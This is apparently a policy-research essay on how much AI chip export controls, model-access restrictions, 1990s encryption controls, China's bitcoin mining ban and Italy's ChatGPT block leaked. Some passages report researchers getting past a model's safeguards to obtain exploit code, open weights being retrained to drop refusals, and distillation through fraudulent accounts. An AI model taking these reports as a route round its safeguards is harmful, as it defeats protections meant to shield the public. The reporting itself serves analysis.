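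Two of the known cases account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list. The larger involves servers made by Super Micro, an American company, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counted the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling. It treated the two cases as separate because Megaspeed seemed to buy from suppliers other than Super Micro.

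That assumption now looks doubtful. On December 8, 2026, American prosecutors alleged that a Chinese electronics executive working on behalf of Megaspeed had conspired to divert servers to China, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, reports that the prosecutors added him to the Super Micro case. If the two cases overlap, Epoch AI's list counts some chips twice, and its total would fall by at most 111,000, to about 171,000. The estimate based on sellers in China would not change, so the number of chips that got past the controls is probably still in the hundreds of thousands.

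### Four sources of computing power

Chinese companies get computing power despite the controls by smuggling chips, but they can also buy the chips that the US allows them to buy, rent restricted chips abroad, or use chips made in China.

| Route | Size in H100-equivalents | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | 290,000 to 1.6 million through 2025 (median 660,000) | How much of the trade has come to light |
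| Buying permitted chips | About 220,000 from the H20; perhaps 100,000 from the H200 in 2026 | Price per chip, and where the chips ended up |
| Renting abroad | Unknown, but probably at least 100,000 | How much of each data centre Chinese companies use |
| Chinese-made chips | Part of a total of about 1.2 million that includes legal imports, through 2025 | How well the chips work for training |

Epoch AI notes that the known smuggling cases, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China imported legally or made itself, which implies a legal and domestic supply of about 1.2 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling brings China's total to about 1.9 million at the end of 2025, about a third of it smuggled. At the top of the estimated range, more than half would be smuggled.

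Reopening H200 sales to China added fewer chips than one might expect, partly because Beijing also had to agree. Deliveries were still negligible in July 2026, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). The first arrived in August under Chinese import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent could each buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and then stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Its interim chief executive gave no reason for the halt. At $25,000 a chip, the price in one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases, the quarter's sales come to just under 100,000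 chips.

Renting is the hardest route to measure, and Epoch AI left it out of its estimate. Megaspeed, which supplies Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, gives some idea of the scale. If the 86,000 processors that Nvidia found at its sites were the same mix of models as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the H20s that China bought. Chinese companies may not have used all of that, but Megaspeed was only one supplier. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the chips.

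Smuggled chips stay in China for as long as they work, and no rule like November's could bring back the 660,000. But Malaysian and American officials can still cut off customers who rent chips in Johor, so the November rule could close much of this route within months. In an early sign of this, Asian data centres that had served Chinese companies were soon looking for American customers to replace them, according to a link to related coverage in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

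Chinese chips were a poor substitute for restricted chips in training AI models until at least early 2025. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China and whose training hardware was public, and found that only two were trained on Chinese chips. TSMC, a foreign company, had made some of the domestic supply for Huawei, China's leading chip designer. The United States was investigating TSMC over those chips when CNAS published its study.

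### How much did smuggling give back?

The leakage rate is the number of smuggled chips divided by the shortfall the controls caused before smuggling is counted. That shortfall depends on how many chips China would have had without the controls. Nobody knows, but we can try several answers. The median estimate of smuggling is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which according to Epoch AI was about 3 percent of the world's stock, so the stock was about 22 million. Suppose China would have had 15 percent of that, or 3.3 million, without the controls. It had about 1.2 million from legal imports and its own factories, so it was 2.1 million short. At the median estimate, smuggling filled 0.66 / 2.1 = 0.31 of that gap.

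| China's assumed share of the world's chips without controls | Gap | Share filled by smuggling: low estimate | Median | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 million | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| 15% | 2.1 million | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The calculation assumes that the controls changed who got chips but not how many were made. That is plausible for these years, when Nvidia could sell nearly everything TSMC produced. Nvidia said in 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations usually brought in 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. American cloud companies have since bought so heavily that China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls, so 15 to 20 percent is a fair guess. On that basis, smuggling alone restored about a fifth to a third of the computing power that the controls took away.

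The full leakage rate is higher, because it also includes rented chips and any Chinese-made chips that exist only because of the controls. In the 15 percent case, those two sources would have to add about 1.4 million H100-equivalents to bring the rate to 1. Rental on that scale would have required several more companies the size of Megaspeed, which is possible but would have been hard to overlook. The controls have therefore very probably reduced China's computing power, perhaps by a lot.

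### Catching smugglers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office, and a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, just after Washington restricted the H20, and that most of the servers eventually went there. Epoch AI therefore modelled the diverted share as between half and all.

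The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty, while the co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). In August, Taiwan indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior manager at Nvidia, over illegal server exports to China (summarised in Slashdot, 2026, *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China*).

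The government had clues well before the arrests. Epoch AI notes that the indictment came long after Commerce put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company. The Megaspeed inquiry was even slower. Commerce opened it in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with the Singapore police that June, when Nvidia also stopped selling to it. The Justice Department then took over. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that in November 2026 the treasury secretary accused Commerce of restricting exports to Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*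 (2026).

If Trump's suggestion is right, the problem was partly a lack of will. Money was certainly short too. CNAS estimated the likely profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 at about $140 million, compared with an annual budget of $55 million for enforcing all American export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which is responsible for the controls, had a total budget of $191 million in 2025, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the following year.

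Fines alone probably don't deter smuggling, because they are rarely imposed. CNAS estimated that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million, over four times the average profit in the three cases. At that ratio, a smuggler who cared only about money would be just about deterred if he expected to pay one time in four, but not one time in ten. The true rate is probably closer to one in ten, because Epoch AI's 25 percent is the chance that a shipment is detected, not that anyone is fined for it. CNAS notes that China's long history of obtaining restricted American technology has rarely led to penalties.

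### The lapse at the Commerce Department

Commerce also left a possible gap in its rules on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, including its subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations in January 2025. In May 2025, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, but did not make clear whether the older requirement still applied.

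On May 31, 2026, Commerce issued guidance saying that the requirement had applied all along. Data centres that had received chips without the proper licence could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington institute that favours stricter controls, treated the guidance as an admission of failure in *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026). A bureau spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the bureau had only clarified rules in place since 2023.

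Either way, sellers had a year when they could plausibly think such sales were legal. No one has published a count of the chips involved. FDD points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, but a boom in data centres there would have caused one anyway. Epoch AI's definition of smuggling excludes these chips because they stayed outside China, so they belong with rented chips in the unmeasured part of the total. Because the owners were allowed to keep them, the new guidance could stop only further sales.

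According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the next fix, the November rule on remote access, although Commerce issued it.

### What the shortage did to Chinese developers

Epoch AI's figures imply that China held about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. The total stock of smuggled chips was roughly equal to that of one American developer, xAI. Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage for years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

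The clearest recent account concerns Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models. According to a Reuters report in The Business Times, the company usually releases a major model every six months, and people familiar with the matter say it expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Cornelißen calculates that Kimi K4 would then not arrive until mid-2027, and cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad had been decisive for its predecessor, Kimi K3. If development time were inversely proportional to computing power, a doubling of the interval would mean that about half of Moonshot's computing power came from abroad. The actual relationship is less simple, but on this account renting computing power abroad was a major leak in the controls, at least for one leading company.

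Moonshot's forecast comes from unnamed people, and it describes a complete cutoff, which the November rule does not impose. A data centre can still provide Chinese customers with the equivalent of 750 H100s without a licence, and a supplier can apply for a licence to provide more. It is also not yet clear how strictly the United States will enforce the rule. The forecast is best read as an upper limit on how much the rule could slow Moonshot in the near term.

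Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. According to The Business Times, one person told Reuters that this was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The same person said the computing rule could push the release into 2027. Chip controls and defences against distillation tightened at about the same time, so the slowdown cannot all be attributed to the controls.

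Developers can also make better use of the chips they have. In the same month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, a company can partly make up for a shortage of chips through research, and counts of H100-equivalents don't include that gain.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

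The strongest objection to the controls is that they could strengthen China's own chipmakers in the long term. Every Nvidia chip that a Chinese company cannot buy is a possible sale for Huawei and its rivals, and the revenue pays for better chips. On this view, the United States gains a few years of advantage but ends up with a competitor it can no longer restrict. According to IST, keeping Chinese companies on American chips was the stated long-term aim of reopening H200 sales.

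Events since then give the objection only partial support. By August 2026, Chinese-made chips dominated the domestic market, according to James. But American controls were not all that kept customers away from Nvidia. When Washington eased them for the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 in January 2026, Beijing restricted imports both times. IST found no sign that the H200 decision had changed China's drive to make its own chips. That drive also predates the controls, since China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014.

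The controls may still have strengthened Beijing's resolve to stop depending on foreign chips. A government that has lost access to a supplier once has good reason not to rely on it again, and relaxing the controls later would not remove that reason. This would be a drawback of the 2022 decision, but it is a weak argument for selling more chips now.

The objection also applies much better to the controls on chips than to those on chipmaking machines. Withholding chips increases demand for Chinese substitutes, but Chinese factories can make fewer of them without the machines. China's army, for example, has been using a growing share of Huawei processors, according to a New York Times report cited by FDD, but it was still buying Nvidia's in 2026.

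## Can a restriction reach software that anyone can copy?

Customs officers can seize a chip, but a program is information, and a copy works as well as the original. In the 1990s the United States still tried to control exports of encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. A key is a number, and the more bits it has, the longer an eavesdropper needs to try every possible value. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, while a 128-bit key has 2⁸⁸ times as many, far too many for any computer to search.

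### Encryption in the 1990s

Until the end of 1996, American law treated encryption software as a munition. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. From 1992, companies could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, so many sold a weaker version abroad than at home.

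Netscape, then the leading web browser, used 128-bit keys in the United States and weaker 40-bit keys in the version it exported. Many Americans used the export version too, because it was easier to get. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message from the export version in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

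Other software did not come from a company that needed a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, and the case ended in January 1996 without charges.

The rules also did not cover books. In 1994 the State Department decided that a cryptography textbook could leave the country but a floppy disk with the same code could not. PGP's supporters therefore printed its source code and legally shipped the books to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

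The courts never fully settled whether the controls were lawful. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish his encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel held that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The appeals court withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. A judge in Washington had rejected a similar claim over the floppy disk. In April 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech but left open whether the controls were justified. It is unclear whether this reasoning would protect the weights of an AI model, since nobody reads weights to learn another person's ideas, as programmers do with source code.

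Foreign suppliers meanwhile filled part of the gap. Two programmers in Australia wrote a free library for encrypting web traffic, which became the basis of OpenSSL, later one of the most widely used encryption programs in the world. RSA Data Security, an American company, hired them and opened an Australian subsidiary to sell the strong products it could not export from California, which was leakage in the strict sense. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong methods.

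The government relaxed its export controls in stages. It moved control of commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, and in January 2000 it let companies sell encryption of any strength to most private customers abroad after a single review. Anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the department. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned.

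The controls caused almost no delay for people abroad who cared about secrecy, since they could get PGP in 1991. Most people used whatever came with their browser, and for ordinary foreign users the controls delayed strong encryption by about five years. Netscape offered Americans 128-bit encryption in 1995, but foreigners could not legally get it in the ordinary American browsers until 2000, apart from exceptions such as online banking. The delay probably had some value to the NSA, which could read weakly encrypted messages more easily, but the agency has never published what it gained.

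The harms are somewhat better known. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, put lost sales at a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year and recommended looser rules. Another harm came to light in March 2015, when security researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. Much web software still contained the weakened export mode, and an attacker could trick a modern browser into using it, then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. Roughly a third of secure websites were vulnerable, fifteen years after the rule that caused the weakness ended.

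### Weights on a server and weights on a disk

Many AI companies keep their models' weights on their own servers. Users send in text and get an answer back, and the company can refuse a customer, record requests, add a filter, or switch the model off for everyone. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these models from open-weight ones.

The weights of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in July 2026, take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast. Downloading them takes about three hours at one gigabit per second. The copy then works without an internet connection, and Moonshot cannot disable it by changing its website or licence. The download does not include safeguards such as filters that run beside a hosted model, and a user can retrain the model not to refuse requests.

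PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, but just holding K3 in memory takes at least 18 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. The chip controls can therefore make the largest open models more expensive to use, even though they cannot undo the release of the files. This is a modest obstacle for most people, since they can rent the chips or pay a company to run the model for them, and smaller open models fit on one machine.

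### Attempts to control weights and access

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American control on exporting model weights. It required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that few if any models had passed. It did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, so the threshold for control would have risen as open models improved. Companies never had to comply because the Commerce Department repealed the rule without enforcing it.

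A much blunter measure followed in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was meant for selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

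On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

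Two weeks later the department exempted a group of trusted partners from the restriction on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the Amazon technique, and access returned the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

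Enforcement of the order went about as well as it could. The order bound one company, which obeyed at once, and it stopped all use of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. It is much less clear that it prevented anyone from getting the dangerous ability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, an attacker had several substitutes throughout the 18 days.

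The legal basis was also shaky. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or code, as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014, the department had concluded that using software on a remote server is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. The government lifted the controls within weeks, so the episode did little to settle whether it can impose such controls again.

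Several countries had already restricted a foreign AI service. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 both as a free app and as downloadable weights. The app sends what people type to servers in China. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data that month, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Australia and Taiwan barred the app from government devices.

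None of these measures affected the weights. Microsoft offered R1 on its own cloud within days of the release, while forbidding its employees to use DeepSeek's app. As limits on the use of DeepSeek's technology, the app bans leaked heavily. But the regulators were mostly worried about personal data going to China, and somebody who runs R1 on a server in Milan sends nothing there, so this substitute for the app met their main concern.

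A rule could forbid publishing weights at all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by an organisation that favours open software, says that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. In October 2026 China proposed narrower rules, which would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), a news report. Their reach would depend largely on whether Chinese officials regard posting weights online as exporting them, much the same question that the American government faced over PGP.

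### How far behind are open models?

Controls on hosted models can withhold only capabilities that no downloadable model has yet, so it matters how far open models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. For each open model, Raschka takes its score on the Progress Index, a scale the testing company Artificial Analysis designed to compare models over time, and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored at least as well.

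Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026. Its score of 337 matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. The best closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The starting date matters because Moonshot had been offering K3.1 Pro through its own app since October 23, when the model was only 52 days behind Fable 5.1. The other 12 days came from Moonshot's choice of when to publish.

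Averages over more models give a slightly longer lag. Epoch AI finds that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. What appears to be an earlier version of the estimate put the average at three months. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones could, and the length closed models could manage was doubling every 5.5 months. This implies a lag of 5.5 × log₂ 1.74, or about 4.4 months.

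| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Best American open model, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |

Public tests may overstate open models' abilities, because developers can train on the same or similar questions. An earlier comparison on 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Open models' true gap with the most advanced developers is therefore probably longer than three or four months, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

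In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December it tested K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as the June version of Mythos, which Anthropic had released about five months before anyone could download K3.1 Pro.

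### How much of this is distillation?

The lag may be short because followers copy stronger models through distillation, which means training on those models' answers. This is cheaper than finding good answers from scratch, and it works on hosted models, even though the follower never sees their weights. The owner can close suspicious accounts, but a determined follower opens more. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot covertly distilled Fable on a large scale, as Forkast reported.

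Kimi K3's uneven results seemed to support the charge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 was well behind the leading American models at writing exploits in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Decoder adds that K3 was also weak at mathematics, although it had come close to Fable on popular benchmarks, and suggests that distillation could account for both weaknesses. Distillation could plausibly explain the weakness at exploits because Anthropic's filters block many hacking questions, so someone copying Fable would collect few answers to them.

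The dates are evidence against Fable being the main source of K3's abilities. Fable came out on June 9, became unavailable on June 12 and returned on July 1, and Moonshot announced K3 on July 16. Anyone distilling Fable without special access therefore had about 18 days, enough to refine a model but hardly enough to build one. Earlier Claude models or other companies' models could have played a larger part.

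K3's skills may also be uneven simply because it had less practice. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Its hacking scores rose steeply in about three months.

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, gave another explanation, saying that a shortage of computing power had forced the company "to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026). Companies often make such claims, but K3's rivals have some reason to believe this one. Thinking Machines, an American developer, used an earlier Kimi model to generate training data for its own model, according to the same article, which is distillation in the opposite direction.

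Nobody has published an estimate of how many months distillation saves. It probably saves some, since a person familiar with Z.AI partly blamed the delay of GLM-5.5 on better defences against distillation. But access to strong models to copy is not enough to explain why Moonshot is ahead of Amazon, which also has far easier access to chips.

### What Moonshot took out

Although no law required it, Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking before releasing it. The company said that it did not want to publish weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It traced this to security material in its general data and security exercises among the practice tasks, and removed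 both while keeping ordinary programming.

It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
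|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, also open | 85.7% |

The extra training raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by less than 10. Even that may overstate the effect. All four scores fit a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 19, 17 and 18 solved. If the test was that size, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, a difference that could easily be chance. Publishing the comparison was unusual, and it makes Moonshot's restraint easier to judge than most. But outsiders cannot check what the company removed. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined came with a full account of its training data.

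Leaving dangerous data out of a model's training is still harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, because there is less ability to recover. In the 1990s, an Australian program called Fortify could turn on strong encryption in the export version of Netscape because the full-strength cipher was still inside it. Similarly, a model that has only learned to refuse still has the underlying ability, and a modest amount of further training brings it back. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of small models' training from the start, and the models then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such texts. They could still use the information when it was in the prompt.

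Moonshot's cut was shallower, affecting only the later stages of training. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3 and left K3's earlier training unchanged. A skilled team could put security exercises back in, though training a model of nearly three trillion parameters on them takes a great deal of hardware. The version without the cuts suggests that this would add about 10 points on Moonshot's own test. An attacker could get a higher score without any retraining by downloading DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

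## How much activity moves when relocation can be measured?

No public count includes emailed photographs or downloaded models, so it is hard to say how much of either a restriction displaced. Bitcoin mining is easier to measure because anyone can estimate the network's total computing power from its public records. Miners' computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle by guessing, and about every ten minutes one of them wins new bitcoins. Their computing power is called the hash rate, and one exahash per second (EH/s) is a billion billion guesses a second.

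### China's ban on bitcoin mining

In May and June 2021, the Chinese government cracked down on bitcoin mining, citing financial stability and energy use. China was still the largest mining country, but its share of the world's hash rate had fallen from 75.5 percent in September 2019 to 46 percent in April 2021, according to *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021). Two later updates from the same University of Cambridge research centre, *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) and *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022), tracked mining after the crackdown.

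| Share of the world's hash rate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |

The global hash rate fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, and recovered to 194 EH/s by December 21, almost its level before China's ban. Some of the recovery came from machines shipped out of China. Many miners were already used to moving. In 2020, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 percent to 61 percent over the rainy season, as miners brought machines from Xinjiang to use cheap hydropower.

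Mining can also leak without any machine leaving China. The bitcoin network adjusts mining difficulty to pay out roughly the same number of coins a day however many miners take part. When Chinese miners switched off, every remaining machine earned more, which gave people elsewhere a reason to buy new ones.

### What the leakage rate was

The Cambridge centre locates miners using data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool can see roughly where each miner's internet connection comes from. Four pools supplied data for the August 2021 map, covering about 44 percent of the network, according to The Block's *Latest data shows the US now leads* (2021). The map is accurate only if the rest of the network was distributed in the same way.

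Miners can also hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their connection through a computer elsewhere. In August 2021, the pools attributed 9 percent of the world's mining to Ireland and Germany, where the centre knew of almost none. In September, China's reported hash rate jumped from zero to 30.5 EH/s. Nobody could have secretly built that much capacity in a month, so the centre thinks many miners had never left China. They had probably used foreign connections at first, then become confident enough to use Chinese ones.

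*The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021) gives Cambridge's estimate of China's Bitcoin hash rate in May 2021 as 70.9 EH/s, or 44 percent of the world total, which leaves about 90 EH/s for other countries. The table compares later months with these figures.

| Assumption | Fall in China (EH/s) | Rise elsewhere (EH/s) | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021, taking reported locations at face value | 70.9 | 30.5 | 0.43 |
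| August 2021, if the "Irish" and "German" miners were in China | 59.8 | 19.4 | 0.32 |
| August 2021, if September's 30.5 EH/s was already running in China | 40.4 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2022, taking reported locations at face value | 31.3 | 57.7 | 1.84 |
| January 2022, if mining elsewhere would have grown 30% anyway | 31.3 | 30.7 | 0.98 |
| January 2022, if mining in China would also have grown 30% | 52.6 | 30.7 | 0.58 |

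The centre's explanation of the September jump fits the third row best. If it is right, hardly any mining had moved abroad by August, and the fall in the world total was a real reduction. By January, the rate was probably between 0.6 and 1. The higher end seems more likely because China's share was already falling before the ban, while the American hash rate had grown by two thirds in the first half of 2021. The ban therefore cut mining worldwide for about half a year, then mostly changed where it happened.

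The January figures are less reliable than the August ones because at least one of the four pools stopped reporting after November 2021. The Cambridge centre also cites research suggesting that the ban worsened bitcoin's environmental footprint, which could happen if the new locations burn more coal.

Beijing cared more about mining at home than abroad, and in January 2022 domestic mining was still 44 percent below its May 2021 level. It later recovered. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* reports that China's share of world mining was 14 percent in October 2025, by one tracker's estimate, with the ban still in force. The world total had passed 1,000 EH/s by then, so China had at least 140 EH/s, about twice its level before the ban, though on far more efficient machines. One miner in Xinjiang told Reuters that the province had more electricity than it could send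 elsewhere. Some local governments had also overbuilt data centres, leaving spare computing power. Canaan, which makes mining machines and can legally sell them in China, earned 30 percent of its revenue there in 2024, up from 3 percent in 2022.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy. It restored access on April 28, after addressing the authority's concerns. The order was therefore a moratorium that applied to OpenAI rather than to its users.

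In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. They compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France, subtracting the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy over the same days, a method called difference-in-differences. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered.

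That result was fragile. Only about 2 percent of these users publish a release on a normal day. The study tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and this was the only one of the eight comparisons that showed a significant change in those two days.

Evidence that people looked for ways round the block is stronger. The study compared Italy with a mix of other EU countries weighted to match Italy's earlier trend. On the first Monday, Google searches about VPNs were 52 percentage points above what that mix predicted, and the gap faded over the next three days. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by nearly 10% that week. Searches don't show whether people succeeded in connecting, but the pattern suggests that many found a way in within days.

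Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced the first version of the study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*. They followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before and after the block. They found no significant effect on output overall. Less experienced users produced more, and project owners accepted more of their code, perhaps because these users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites the original finding as evidence of how much losing access can matter.

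By contrast, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found that Italian developers' output fell by 6.4 percent. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, including the whole block. Output fell by about 15 percent among the newest quarter of users and did not fall significantly among more experienced users.

The two studies reach different results for beginners, and their methods explain only part of the gap. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed half of their users as less experienced and measured whether each was active on a given day, whereas Bonabi and colleagues measured how much each did in a week. The block probably reduced developers' output by a few percent at most, but its effect on beginners is unsettled.

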